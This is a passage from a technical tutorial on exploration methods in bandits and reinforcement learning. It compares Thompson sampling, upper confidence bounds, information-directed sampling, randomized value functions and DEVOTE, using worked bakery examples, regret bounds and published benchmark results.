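|---|---|---|
| Greedy | The highest $\mu(a)$ | A mean for each action |
| Epsilon-greedy | A random action with probability $\epsilon$, otherwise the highest $\mu(a)$ | A mean for each action |
| Upper confidence bound | The highest $\mu(a) + c\,\sigma(a)$ | A mean and a width for each action |
| Thompson sampling | The highest $\tilde f(a)$ | One draw that is consistent across actions |
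| Information-directed sampling | A random action, with the probabilities that minimise squared expected regret divided by information gained | An expected regret and an information gain for each action |

Epsilon-greedy is the simplest form of random dithering, which explores without regard to what the agent knows. Under an upper confidence bound, the agent can choose an action because its estimated value is high or because the agent knows little about it. The multiplier $c$ on the uncertainty term usually grows slowly with time. UCB1, a classic version, adds $\sqrt{2\ln t/N(a)}$ to an action's average reward so far, where $t$ is the total number of trials and $N(a)$ is the number of times the agent has tried that action. The added term grows while an action goes unused, so the agent eventually tries the action again.

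Thompson sampling dates from 1933. With an epistemic neural network, each round has four steps:

1. Draw one value of the epistemic index $z$.
2. Predict the average reward of every action using that same $z$.
3. Take the action with the highest prediction.
4. Update the network on the result, and draw a new $z$ for the next round.

The agent then chooses each action with probability equal to the posterior probability that it is the best one. As evidence against an action builds up, the agent tries it less often, without needing a tuned confidence-interval width or exploration schedule.

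Russo and Van Roy (2017) proposed the last rule in the table in *Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling*. In this rule, information gain is the mutual information between the identity of the best action and the next outcome. Expected predictive information gain concerns a future outcome that may have no bearing on which action is best.

### One morning under each rule

The bakery can fill its free place on the counter with white rolls, rye loaves or spelt loaves. White rolls sell out on 75% of days in every town. As before, rye sells out on 90% of days in half of all towns and on 10% in the other half. Spelt sells out on 80% of days in the towns where rye sells well and on 20% in the others. Each sell-out is worth 1. Across towns, the sell-out rate has a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0 for white rolls, 0.5 and 0.4 for rye, and 0.5 and 0.3 for spelt.

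The greedy rule picks white rolls and will do so every day, because selling them reveals nothing about the town. Epsilon-greedy with $\epsilon = 0.1$ picks rye and spelt on about 3% of days each. The upper confidence bound rule with $c = 1$ picks rye, because the bounds are 0.75, 0.9 and 0.8. Thompson sampling draws a rye-loving town half the time and picks rye. Otherwise it picks white rolls.

Information-directed sampling takes more arithmetic. Rye is best in one sort of town and white rolls in the other, so an owner who knew the town would average 0.825. The expected regrets are therefore 0.075 for white, 0.325 for rye and 0.325 for spelt. One day's sales reveal 0, 0.368 and 0.193 nats about which product is best. Spelt costs as much as rye and reveals less, so it drops out. If $q$ is the probability of choosing rye, the rule minimises

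$$\frac{(0.075 + 0.25q)^2}{0.368\,q},$$

which gives $q = 0.3$.

| Rule | White | Rye | Spelt | Expected regret | Information (nats) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.075 | 0 | Infinite |
| Epsilon-greedy | 93% | 3% | 3% | 0.092 | 0.019 | 0.45 |
| Upper confidence bound | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.325 | 0.368 | 0.29 |
| Thompson sampling | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0.200 | 0.184 | 0.22 |
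| Information-directed sampling | 70% | 30% | 0% | 0.150 | 0.110 | 0.20 |

The choice with the lowest ratio is not always the best. With a hundred days ahead, a first trial of rye gives up 0.25 and gains an average of 0.035 on each later day, so the owner should run it at once, as under the upper confidence bound rule, because randomising only delays it. Russo and Van Roy randomise because their rule does not depend on how much time is left. Suppose a known action yields 0.5 on average, and an unknown one yields either 0.75 or 0.25. A rule that ignores time and always gives the same choice for the same beliefs must either stop selecting the unknown action once beliefs about it are pessimistic enough, after which it provides no more information, or keep selecting it forever, however bad the results.

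### When the uncertainty is wrong

Every rule suffers if the estimated means are wrong, but the greedy rule cannot recover if it underestimates an action and stops taking it. Epsilon-greedy can recover, and it needs no estimate of uncertainty. However, a fixed $\epsilon$ keeps losing reward even after the agent has learned which action is best. In a town that dislikes rye, the random trials of rye and spelt reduce reward by an average of 0.04 a day indefinitely. Lowering $\epsilon$ over time avoids this, but the designer has to choose the schedule without knowing how quickly the agent will learn.

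An agent that uses upper confidence bounds can abandon the best action for good if a width is too narrow. If the network's widths are half the correct size, the bounds for rye and spelt fall to 0.7 and 0.65, below the 0.75 for white rolls. The agent then never tries rye, and in a rye-loving town it loses 0.15 a day. Even with correct widths, the agent can abandon rye if $c$ stays at 1. In a rye-loving town, rye has a one-in-ten chance of not selling out on its first trial. If that happens, its bound drops to 0.42 and the agent never tries it again. The logarithm in UCB1 prevents this kind of permanent mistake.

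A width that is too large wastes trials. With three times the correct width, the bound for rye after one failure is 0.90 instead of 0.42, so the agent tries rye again, at an expected loss of 0.57. Russo and Van Roy measured greater waste in a bandit with ten actions, normally distributed rewards and 1,000 rounds. A rule whose width came from a regret theorem had an average regret of 157.6. By the last round, its multiplier was at least 5.8 standard deviations. When they tuned the multiplier on the same problem, it ended at about 2.5 and regret fell to 53.8, compared with 69.1 for Thompson sampling. A width that is safe for a proof can therefore perform poorly, although a real agent may have no practice problem on which to tune it.

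Thompson sampling has the same two problems. If no draw ever makes rye look good, the agent never sells it. If the spread of the draws does not shrink as data arrive, which happens with dropout at a fixed rate, the agent may keep selling rye half the time in a town that dislikes it, which costs 0.325 a day.

Thompson sampling also goes wrong if the agent draws a new function for each action. In the example, the agent can draw a rye-hating town when it evaluates rye and a spelt-loving town when it evaluates spelt. As a result, it picks spelt a quarter of the time, although spelt is not the best product in either sort of town. The error grows with the number of related actions. Suppose the bakery has 30 varieties of rye that all sell equally well in any given town, and one of them has failed to sell out. The probability of a rye-loving town is now 10%, so an agent that uses one draw for all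 actions picks a rye loaf 10% of the time. With separate draws, at least one variety looks good 96% of the time. An agent that uses upper confidence bounds does not need draws, but it still needs the correlations between actions when it updates, because one failure should lower the bounds of all 30 varieties.

### A regret bound from the information ratio

For a rule that picks actions with probabilities $\pi$, Russo and Van Roy define the information ratio in round $t$ as

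$$\Psi_t(\pi) = \frac{\Delta_t(\pi)^2}{g_t(\pi)},$$

where $\Delta_t$ is the expected regret of that round and $g_t$ is the information gain about the best action $A^*$. A low ratio means that the agent accepts a large regret only when it expects to learn a lot.

The gain $g_t$ is the expected fall in the entropy of $A^*$. Entropy cannot go below zero, so the gains over all rounds add up to at most the starting entropy, $H(A^*)$. Since $\Delta_t = \sqrt{\Psi_t g_t}$, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

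$$\mathbb{E}[\text{Regret}(T)] = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}\big[\sqrt{\Psi_t g_t}\big] \le \sqrt{\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}[\Psi_t]}\,\sqrt{\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}[g_t]} \le \sqrt{\bar\Psi\, H(A^*)\, T},$$

where $\bar\Psi$ is the average expected ratio. This holds for any rule, so a designer only has to bound its ratio.

For Thompson sampling with $K$ actions and rewards between 0 and 1, the ratio is at most $K/2$. Let $p_a$ be the probability that $a$ is best, and let $d_{ab}$ be the change in the expected reward of $a$ on learning that $b$ is best. Then

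$$\Delta_t^2 = \Big(\sum_a p_a d_{aa}\Big)^2 \le K\sum_a p_a^2 d_{aa}^2 \le K\sum_{a,b} p_a p_b d_{ab}^2 \le \frac{K}{2}\, g_t.$$

The first inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz again, the second adds nonnegative terms, and the third is Pinsker's inequality. Since $H(A^*)$ is at most $\ln K$, regret is at most $\sqrt{\frac{1}{2}KT\ln K}$, which is the first term in the bound for approximate Thompson sampling. Information-directed sampling minimises the ratio in every round, so the same bound applies to it.

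The bound is lower when trying one action gives information about others. If the average reward is a linear function of $d$ known features, the ratio is at most $d/2$ however many actions there are. With 1,000 actions, ten features and 10,000 rounds, the bound is 588, compared with 5,877 for unrelated actions. All these results assume an exact posterior. A network whose predictions ignore the shared structure would not get the benefit.

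### Actions that only inform

Thompson sampling never takes an action that has zero posterior probability of being best. Russo and Van Roy construct a bandit in which this leads to high regret. One of $K$ actions gives a reward of 1 and the others give 0. A further action gives $1/(2\theta)$, where $\theta$ is the number of the winning action. Its reward is at most 0.5, so it is never the best action, but trying it once identifies the winner. Thompson sampling never takes it and instead tries the other actions one at a time, so with $K = 100$ its regret averages 49.5. A rule based on an upper confidence bound also never takes the revealing action. Information-directed sampling takes it first, and its total regret is less than 1.

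This version of the example is easy when $K$ is at least 4, because the revealing action also has the highest average reward. With 100 actions, its average reward is 0.026, against 0.01 for each of the others, so even the greedy rule would take it. In a harder version, a bakery can close for a day, earning nothing, to survey its customers and learn which one of 100 products will sell. The survey has an expected regret of 1 and reveals 4.6 nats, while trying a product has an expected regret of 0.99 and reveals 0.056 nats. The ratios of squared regret to information gain are 0.22 for the survey and 17.5 for a product. Information-directed sampling therefore runs the survey, whereas the greedy rule and Thompson sampling try the products one by one. A network that treated survey answers and sales as independent would assign the survey an information gain of zero, so information-directed sampling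 would not run it either.

Asking a person a question is an action of this kind. Jeon and Van Roy (2024), in *Aligning AI Agents via Information-Directed Sampling*, study an agent that never sees its reward, which depends both on what happens and on what a human prefers. The agent can ask about the human's preferences, with a penalty of 1 per question. A question is never the best action in itself, so Thompson sampling never asks one. Its choices are therefore unrelated to the preferences, and its average reward stays at 0.5. They prove that the average regret per round of information-directed sampling falls towards zero. Asking at regular intervals for ever does not achieve this, and neither does a fixed period of questions followed by greedy choice, since there is always some chance that the period ended too soon.

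The main drawback of information-directed sampling is the computation it requires. Some optimal set of probabilities always uses at most two actions, so software can check every pair. The information gain is harder to compute, but the agent can replace it with a simpler quantity. It draws many prediction functions, groups them by which action they rank highest, and averages each action's predicted reward within each group. The variance of an action's averages across groups, weighted by group size, measures how much the action reveals. This variance is 0.16 for rye and zero for white rolls. For rewards between 0 and 1, twice the variance is never more than the true information gain, and a rule that uses the variance instead of the gain keeps the $K/2$ and $d/2$ bounds.

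On a bandit with ten unrelated actions, rewards of 0 or 1 and 1,000 rounds, Russo and Van Roy report an average regret of 18.0 for full information-directed sampling and 18.1 for its variance version. Average regret was 22.8 for an upper confidence bound rule based on posterior quantiles, 28.1 for Thompson sampling and 130.7 for UCB1. Information-directed sampling took about 11 milliseconds per decision, and Thompson sampling took about 25 microseconds. These agents had exact posteriors, so the results do not show how the rules compare when a neural network estimates the uncertainty.

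### Comparisons with neural networks

Riquelme, Tucker and Snoek (2018), in *Deep Bayesian Bandits Showdown*, ran an early comparison that is now mainly of historical interest because it predates epinets and omitted prior functions. They turned eight datasets into contextual bandits, in which the agent sees a description of each case before it acts. In four, the agent picked a label and learned only whether it was right. The others had graded rewards, such as joke ratings or portfolio returns. The networks had two hidden layers of 100 units, and most of the agents used Thompson sampling.

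They also built the wheel bandit, a problem that requires exploration. Each case is a random point in a disc. One safe action gives a reward of 1.2 everywhere, and four others usually give 1. Near the rim, one of those four gives 50, depending on the quadrant. The table shows regret as a percentage of the regret from random choice. Its wheel results are for a version with about 10% of the points near the rim. The average ranks cover all the versions tested, and random choice is last at 51.

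| Method, default settings | Average rank | Statlog | Covertype | Wheel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Bayesian linear model | 13.9 | 7.3 | 34.0 | 10.7 |
| Bayesian last layer | 22.0 | 0.9 | 29.9 | 11.4 |
| Bootstrapped ensemble | 22.4 | 0.7 | 26.2 | 102.6 |
| Epsilon-greedy network | 23.6 | 2.1 | 27.4 | 85.4 |
| Greedy network | 28.7 | 2.9 | 27.7 | 104.7 |
| Dropout | 30.5 | 2.4 | 30.7 | 108.2 |
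| Bayes by backprop | 39.8 | 12.6 | 58.2 | 102.4 |

The Bayesian last layer was the only network method in the table that did well on both the real datasets and the wheel. Its linear regression for each action is exact and updates after every observation, while the network that supplies the features retrains less often. Riquelme and colleagues suspect that this separation explains its success, because methods that learn features and uncertainty together need more training than an agent can do between decisions. For Bayes by backprop, the amount of training mattered far more than the error in its approximation. The bootstrapped networks probably all ranked the safe action highest, a kind of failure that prior functions address.

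The exact linear model had the best average rank, even though it predicted much worse than the networks on Statlog. Good uncertainty estimates can evidently make up for a crude model on some problems, but the result also suggests that a network was unnecessary for several of the datasets.

Ignoring correlations between weights can also lead to poor choices. Suppose two weights each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of −0.9. Their sum has a variance of 0.2, but drawing them independently with the same variances raises this to 2, so the agent acts on implausible combinations of weights. Another approximation also drops the correlation but shrinks each variance to 0.19, which gives the sum a variance of 0.38. On Covertype, the linear model that dropped the correlations and kept the full variances had 95% of the regret of random choice. The one that shrank the variances had 34%, the same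 as the exact posterior.

*Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits* (Anand and Liaw, 2025) compares newer methods on six datasets, with five runs each. The NeuralUCB agent computes its width from the last layer's features $\phi$ as $\sqrt{\phi^\top Z^{-1}\phi}$, where $Z$ is a multiple of the identity matrix plus the sum of $\phi\phi^\top$ over past choices. The width is small when the features resemble those of earlier choices. The Thompson sampling agent draws its weights by Langevin sampling, a form of MCMC. The table gives total regret over 10,000 rounds (15,000 for Covertype).

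| Dataset | Neural epsilon-greedy | NeuralUCB | Langevin Thompson sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 2,658 | 2,444 | 2,457 |
| Covertype | 4,629 | 4,798 | 7,594 |
| Magic Telescope | 2,005 | 2,112 | 2,220 |
| Mushroom | 154 | 214 | 351 |
| Shuttle | 372 | 2,981 | 210 |
| MNIST | 1,905 | 1,719 | 1,706 |

Epsilon-greedy, with an $\epsilon$ that fell over time, had the lowest regret on three of the six datasets. Many of the other gaps are small compared with the variation between runs. On Shuttle, NeuralUCB's standard deviation was larger than its mean, so a few bad runs probably account for its high mean.

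Anand and Liaw also tested a bonus that favours draws predicting high rewards. The bonus improves the best known guarantee for linear problems with exact posteriors. With neural networks, however, it raised regret from 2,457 to 3,505 on Adult and from 1,706 to 2,882 on MNIST, so more optimism evidently does not correct for an inaccurate posterior.

More recent work uses networks trained in advance, such as TabPFN, instead of training one during the run. *PFN-TS* (2026) applies Thompson sampling to such networks, and *Bootstrap-Conditioned Action Selection with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) also uses pretrained models to choose actions.

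### When greedy choice is enough

The strong results for epsilon-greedy suggest that some problems may need little deliberate exploration. If customers differ enough, an agent that always makes the best-looking choice will still try different actions on different customers. Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2017), in *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits*, prove that a greedy method can then learn as fast as any other. This matters in fields such as medicine, where giving a patient a treatment that looks worse may be unethical.

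Their theorem covers two actions, each with a reward that is a linear function of the context $X$ plus noise. The contexts are independent draws from one distribution, and both the contexts and the coefficients are bounded. Cases in which the two actions are almost equally good must also be rare enough. The main condition, covariate diversity, requires a constant $\lambda_0 > 0$ such that for every direction $u$,

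$$\lambda_{\min}\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[XX^\top\,\mathbb{1}\{X^\top u \ge 0\}\big]\Big) \ge \lambda_0,$$

where $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue. Whatever the current estimates are, the greedy rule splits the contexts into two halves along some direction $u$ and assigns one action to each half. The condition guarantees that each half comes up regularly and contains enough variety to estimate every coefficient. Both sets of estimates therefore keep improving, and regret grows only as the logarithm of $T$, which is the best possible rate.

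The condition holds for contexts distributed uniformly on a region around zero, and for lists of independent features that are each +1 or −1 with equal probability. *Greedy Algorithm almost Dominates in Smoothed Contextual Bandits* (2020) compares algorithms on the same problem and finds that greedy choice almost matches the best possible Bayesian regret rate when the contexts are diverse enough. Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi also cite an experiment by Bietti and colleagues in which greedy choice beat a wide range of bandit algorithms on more than 400 of 524 datasets.

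But a linear model with a constant term never meets the condition, because one action can look worse in every context. Suppose a plain cake earns 5 a day and a fruit cake earns $6 + x$, where $x$ depends on the weather and is uniform between −1 and 1. After a few unlucky days, the agent estimates the fruit cake's profit as $3 + x$. This is at most 4, so an agent following the greedy rule never offers the fruit cake again and loses an average of 1 a day. If $x$ ranged from −3 to 3, the fruit cake would still look better on one day in six, and the agent could correct its estimate by offering it then. The white rolls and rye loaves are a more extreme case, with no context.

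With more than two actions, the greedy rule may still succeed, but the theorem no longer guarantees it. Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi therefore propose Greedy-First, which starts by choosing greedily and checks whether the data for each action are becoming varied enough to estimate its coefficients. If not, it switches to a standard exploration algorithm. Greedy-First's guarantee covers linear rewards, where a matrix of past contexts shows which coefficients the data can determine. A neural network has no equally reliable check, because the features it learns may omit a difference the agent has not yet explored.

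## Exploring over many steps with uncertain value estimates

Suppose the bakery's owner wants to sell a bread that needs its own starter, a mixture of flour and water that must be fed every day for a week before it can be used. Each feeding uses a little flour, one missed day kills the starter, and the owner learns nothing from the feedings about whether customers will like the bread. An owner who considers only the reward and information from the next action never begins, because the first feeding provides neither. If the owner instead tosses a coin each morning to decide whether to feed the starter, it survives the week once in 128 attempts on average.

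The usual bandit rules compare actions by what each one earns or reveals immediately. When actions also change the state, an action can be worth taking just because it brings the agent closer to a state where it can learn something. In *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions*, Osband, Van Roy and colleagues (2017) use the term "deep exploration" for methods that account for this.

### The DeepSea grid

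Their test problem, DeepSea, is a grid with $N$ rows and $N$ columns. The agent starts in the top left corner, and each move takes it down one row and one column to the left or right. An episode is one trip to the bottom. A chest in the bottom right corner contains either treasure, with a reward of $1$, or a bomb, with a reward of $-1$, with equal probability. The agent opens the chest only by moving right $N$ times in a row, and each move right has a reward of $-0.01/N$. The agent knows all of this except what the chest contains and which of its two actions moves it right in each cell. Trying either action in a cell reveals what both do there.

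An agent that moves at random opens the chest with probability $2^{-N}$ in each episode, so it needs $2^N$ episodes on average, or 1,024 for a grid of size 10 and about $10^{15}$ for size 50. A greedy agent does even worse, because the chest's expected reward is zero and moving towards it reduces the agent's total reward. An agent that also values immediate information stops moving right once it has learned what the actions do in the first cell.

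| Method | Expected episodes to learn the best policy |
|---|---|
| Greedy choice | Infinite |
| Valuing only immediate information | Infinite |
| Random dithering | On the order of $2^N$ |
| Optimism | About $N$ at most |
| One random value function per episode | About $2N$ at most |
| Best possible | About $N/2$ |

The optimistic agent assumes the chest contains treasure until it finds out otherwise, so it moves right whenever it knows how. The randomised agent uses Thompson sampling. It draws a value function from its posterior before each episode, then takes the action with the highest value under that function throughout the episode. In half of the draws, the chest contains treasure, and in those episodes the agent behaves like the optimistic one.

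The agent has to keep the same draw for the whole episode. Suppose it already knows the way to the chest in a grid of size 10. With one draw per episode, it reaches the chest with probability one half. If it makes a new draw at every step, it needs ten draws in a row in which the chest holds treasure. The probability of that is 1 in 1,024, which is no better than moving at random. Osband and colleagues point out that an early sampling algorithm by Dearden and colleagues had this flaw.

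### Randomized value functions

Drawing from the exact posterior over value functions is rarely feasible. Randomized least-squares value iteration (RLSVI) instead fits an ordinary value function to randomly altered data. It starts with a value of zero for having no steps left, then works out values for one step, two steps and so on. If $Q_{\theta_h}$ is the estimate with $h$ steps left, the next one is

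$$\theta_{h+1} = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{t} \Big(r_t + z_t + \max_{a'} Q_{\theta_h}(s'_t, a') - Q_\theta(s_t, a_t)\Big)^2 + \frac{v}{\lambda}\,\|\theta - \theta^p\|^2,$$

where each stored transition $t$ goes from state $s_t$ to $s'_t$, $z_t$ is normal noise with variance $v$, and $\theta^p$ is a draw from a prior with variance $\lambda$. Without $z_t$ and with a fixed $\theta^p$, this is ordinary least-squares value iteration. For a single step and a linear function, it is the exact procedure for drawing from the posterior that also justifies prior functions.

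The noise makes the agent explore because it spreads backwards from later states to earlier ones. Suppose the agent stores a separate value for each action in each state and the prior is weak. After $n$ trials of an action, the noise in its estimated value has variance $v/n$, so the noise is large only for actions with few trials. The values of earlier states that lead to such an action inherit its noise, because their targets include its value. In an episode where the noise happens to be positive, the agent heads for that action from many steps away.

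The noise $z_t$ has to stay the same while the algorithm works through the different numbers of steps. If a plan uses one uncertain action four times and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, sharing the noise gives the plan's value a standard deviation of 4. With fresh noise each time, the draws partly cancel and the standard deviation is only 2, so the agent is less likely to value the plan highly enough to try it.

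Osband and colleagues prove a regret bound for this agent when it stores separate values. With $X$ possible states at each of $H$ steps, $A$ actions and $L$ episodes, average regret over the prior grows no faster than $H^2\sqrt{XAL}$, apart from logarithmic factors. The number of episodes needed for near-optimal behaviour therefore grows in proportion to the number of states, so the agent needs less data than it would take to learn every transition probability. The proof assumes rewards of 0 or 1 and independent priors. It also sets the prior mean of every value to $H$, the highest possible total reward, so the agent starts optimistic and does not rely on random draws alone to explore.

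### Bootstrapped DQN and epistemic networks

A deep Q-network (DQN) is a neural network that takes a state and outputs a value for each action. It learns from stored transitions, and an older copy of the network supplies the values of the next states. Bootstrapped DQN trains $K$ such networks:

1. Before each episode, pick one member $k$ at random.
2. In every state, take the action with the highest value according to that member.
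3. Add each transition to each member's own dataset with probability one half.
4. Train each member on its own data, using its own older copy for the values of next states.

In the version with prior functions $p_k$, member $k$'s loss on a transition is

$$\Big(r + \gamma \max_{a'}\,(f_{\bar\theta_k} + p_k)(s',a') - (f_{\theta_k} + p_k)(s,a)\Big)^2,$$

where $f_{\theta_k}$ is the member's trainable network and $\bar\theta_k$ are the older copy's parameters. Because each member learns from its own predictions, one that is optimistic about a distant state passes this optimism back to the states that lead there. If all members learned from their average prediction, much of the disagreement would be lost on the way.

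*Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* extends this to any epistemic network by drawing an index $z$ before each episode instead of the number of an ensemble member. It compares six networks on bsuite, a collection of small reinforcement learning problems that includes DeepSea. Only the epinet and the ensemble with prior functions consistently solved large DeepSea grids. A hypermodel improved exploration but failed on the hardest problems, while dropout and a plain ensemble performed much like a single DQN. Across bsuite, the epinet did about as well as the ensemble with prior functions with orders of magnitude less computation, but it was more sensitive to the scale of the rewards. The agents first took 100 random steps to set the scale of the prior functions.

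The same paper repeats the earlier test of whether prediction scores correlate with success, this time including the epinet. On a bandit with 1,000 actions, performance correlated at 0.73 (interval 0.65 to 0.81) with the quality of joint predictions on the Neural Testbed, and at −0.01 (−0.23 to 0.21) with the quality of single predictions. Other advantages of prior functions may again explain part of the correlation with joint predictions. The pattern was similar on bsuite, whose problems do not come from random neural networks, so the pattern does not depend on prior functions that closely match the truth.

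Ensembles can also improve performance for reasons unrelated to exploration, such as more stable training. Those reasons cannot explain the DeepSea results, because the plain ensemble did no better than a single network there.

### The uncertainty Bellman equation

An agent can also estimate its uncertainty about values directly. A Bellman equation sets the value of an action equal to its expected reward plus the expected value of what follows. O'Donoghue, Osband and colleagues (2017), in *The Uncertainty Bellman Equation and Exploration*, derive a similar equation for variance:

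$$u(s,a) = \nu(s,a) + \sum_{s',a'} \pi(a' \mid s')\,\bar P(s' \mid s,a)\,u(s',a'),$$

where $\bar P$ is the average transition probability under the posterior and $\nu$ is the local uncertainty, which comes from not knowing the reward and the next state. With discounting, the sum is multiplied by $\gamma^2$. They prove that $u$ is at least the posterior variance of the value for a fixed policy $\pi$, provided that rewards are bounded and the agent never returns to a state within an episode. *Model-Based Epistemic Variance of Values for Risk-Aware Policy Optimization* (2023) replaces this upper bound with an exact equation, under assumptions of its own. Its local term is the variance of the next value under the average model minus the average of the variances under each plausible model, which removes the part due to chance.

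The equation adds variances because adding standard deviations exaggerates uncertainty. Suppose one action leads to a single uncertain reward with variance 1, and another leads through ten states with independent uncertain rewards of variance 0.1 each. Both totals have variance 1. But an agent that adds a bonus of one standard deviation in every state gives the first action a total bonus of 1 and the second 3.16. It has to try the second action ten times as often before the bonuses are equal. In a simulation of this case where the first action was better, an agent with these bonuses took much longer to discover that.

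For neural networks, O'Donoghue and colleagues estimate the local uncertainty from the features in the last layer, in much the same way as NeuralUCB does. A second output of the network learns $u$. The agent then picks the action with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + \beta\,\zeta_a\sqrt{u(s,a)},$$

where $\beta$ is a constant and $\zeta_a$ is a fresh standard normal draw for each action at each step.

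### Correct variances are not enough for sampling

These fresh draws recreate the problem from DeepSea. Suppose again that the agent knows the way to the chest but has not opened it. In each cell on the diagonal, the value of moving right is equally likely to be about 1 or about 0, so its variance is about 0.25. Even if the agent stores all these variances correctly, they do not show that the values in all the diagonal cells depend on the same chest. If the agent draws the values independently, moving right looks best in each cell with probability one half, and a grid of size 10 again takes about 1,024 episodes.

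*Successor Uncertainties* (Janz, Hron and colleagues, 2018) proves a general version. Suppose the drawn values are independent across states and actions, and the distributions for the actions in each state are symmetric around the same number. The agent then carries out any given sequence of $L$ actions with probability at most $2^{-L}$, however large or small the variances are. The paper also shows that Thompson sampling does not need correct variances. Multiplying every drawn value function by ten makes the variances 100 times as large but does not change the agent's actions.

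Correct variances help an agent more if it adds a bonus for uncertainty to its value estimates than if it samples from them. The bonus raises the value of moving right in every cell on the diagonal at once, so the agent heads for the chest without modeling how the values depend on one another.

Janz and colleagues' own algorithm, Successor Uncertainties, restores the dependence for sampling. It models the reward as $\phi(s,a)^\top w$, where $\phi$ is a list of features and $w$ a list of uncertain weights. A network learns $\psi(s,a)$, the expected discounted sum of future features, so that

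$$Q(s,a) = \psi(s,a)^\top w.$$

One draw of $w$ gives consistent values for all states. The method does not account for uncertainty about transition probabilities, so it may explore too little when the agent does not know which states its actions lead to.

Another approach makes random draws more optimistic. *Randomized Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with General Value Function Approximation* (2021) fits several randomly altered value functions and takes the highest estimate. If ten independent estimates each have an even chance of being optimistic, there is a 99.9% chance that at least one is. On a DeepSea grid of size 10, the method did about as well as one that uses upper confidence bounds.

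### Novelty bonuses

A simpler way to encourage exploration is to give the agent a bonus reward for reaching unfamiliar states. When there are few states, the bonus can be $\beta/\sqrt{n(s)}$, where $n(s)$ is the number of visits to state $s$ so far. When the states are images, almost every state is new, so some methods estimate a "pseudo-count" from a model of how common similar images have been. Random network distillation (RND) trains one network to copy the output of a fixed random network on the states the agent visits, and uses the remaining error as the bonus. Since the agent learns a value function that includes future bonuses, it can plan several steps ahead to reach something new.

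These bonuses measure how unfamiliar a state is, which may have little to do with how much the agent could gain from learning about it. The bakery could use a new colour of paper bag every day without running out, but the owner has good reason to think the colour doesn't affect sales. Osband and colleagues argue that pseudo-counts work well only when the model's measure of similarity suits the task, and the model does not learn this measure from the task.

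O'Donoghue and colleagues compared their method with an exploration bonus on 57 Atari games. The bonus was the square root of the local uncertainty estimate that their method also used. Each agent trained on 200 million frames per game, with three runs.

| Agent | Median score, as % of human score | Games above human level |
|---|---|---|
| DQN with epsilon-greedy | 79 | 21 |
| DQN with a bonus | 77 | 24 |
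| Uncertainty Bellman equation, one-step updates | 95 | 26 |
| Uncertainty Bellman equation, 150-step updates | 126 | 35 |

The bonus was the best method in only seven games and slightly lowered the median. This is evidence against one type of bonus with one scale for all games, so it does not rule out gains from RND or from better tuning. The scores also come from each agent's best evaluation period, which favours agents whose performance fluctuates.

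Comparisons between published Atari scores are even harder to interpret. O'Donoghue and colleagues note that earlier agents with pseudo-count bonuses also learned from the total reward of whole episodes, which greatly improves DQN for reasons unrelated to exploration. Bootstrapped DQN used Double DQN, a variant that also improves on DQN for reasons unrelated to exploration. Janz and colleagues report that Successor Uncertainties beat Bootstrapped DQN on 36 of 49 games and the uncertainty Bellman equation on 43. These results are all from 2018 or earlier and are now mainly of historical interest.

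The uncertainty Bellman equation improved on epsilon-greedy in most Atari games even though its draws are independent, so many of these games probably do not require long, coordinated sequences of actions. Montezuma's Revenge does require them, and the version with 150-step updates reached about 3,000 points there after 500 million frames, enough to get through several rooms.

### DEVOTE

*Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues, 2026) investigates why value functions with prior functions work well on some tasks and badly on others. It identifies three separate failures, and its algorithm, DEVOTE, combines a remedy for each.

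**Uncertainty collapses between data points.** Prior functions usually come from random networks with ReLU units, and in a one-dimensional test these were almost straight lines. Matching the data in a few places therefore cancelled them in the gaps as well, just as two temperatures are enough to cancel straight-line priors in the bread-sales example. DEVOTE uses sums of random cosine waves instead:

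$$g(x,z) = \sqrt{\frac{2}{m}}\,\sum_{i=1}^{m} \cos(\omega_{z,i}^\top x + b_{z,i}),$$

where the frequencies $\omega_{z,i}$ and shifts $b_{z,i}$ are random but fixed for each index $z$. A setting called the length scale determines how quickly the waves vary, and so how far from the data the uncertainty returns.

On eight standard regression datasets, Diaz-Bone and colleagues removed the middle third of the data along one input and checked whether uncertainty was higher for badly predicted points in the gap than for familiar ones. On average, it was higher in 84% of these pairs with cosine priors, 75% with ReLU priors and 73% with a bootstrapped ensemble. But the cosine priors were no better at predicting the size of the errors. The correlation between uncertainty and error was about 0.18 for both types of prior and 0.30 for the bootstrapped ensemble.

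**The prior function leaks into the reward.** In the loss for Bootstrapped DQN with prior functions, the trainable network has to learn from an effective reward of

$$r + \gamma\,g(s',a',z) - g(s,a,z).$$

If the real reward is 0, $\gamma$ is 0.9, and the prior function is −1 now and 3 at the next step, the effective reward is 3.7. Over a long path, the prior terms cancel except for the first, so exact learning would remove them. A network that learns from limited data and its own estimates makes errors, and these errors spread to other states.

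DEVOTE therefore divides the work among three networks. The base network $b$ learns the value of the task from rewards alone. The corrector $c$ learns to cancel the prior function on visited states and actions, so $g + c$ is close to zero there and usually larger elsewhere. A third network $m$ learns how much of this remainder the agent can expect to meet later. With bars for slowly updated copies, the loss is

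$$\big(r + \gamma\,\bar b(s',a') - b(s,a)\big)^2 + \big((g + c)(s,a,z)\big)^2 + \big(\gamma\,(g + \bar c + \bar m)(s',a',z) - m(s,a,z)\big)^2.$$

To test this change alone, Diaz-Bone and colleagues froze a partly trained policy and learned only its value function. In a task where a moving cart must swing up a pole, separating the losses made uncertainty a better guide to both unfamiliar states and errors in value. On a simulated running robot, separating the losses helped only when the length scale was 2.5 or more.

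For exploration, DEVOTE replaces the remainder $g + c$ in the last term with its absolute value, so that positive and negative remainders don't cancel along a path. One policy then maximises the base value. A second policy, which collects all the data, maximises the base value plus the average of $m + |g + c|$ over values of $z$.

**The network loses its ability to adapt.** As the agent explores, the unfamiliar states keep changing, and a network that has trained for a long time may stop responding. At regular intervals, DEVOTE moves the parameters $\theta$ of $m$ and the exploring policy part of the way towards a new random initialisation $\theta_0$:

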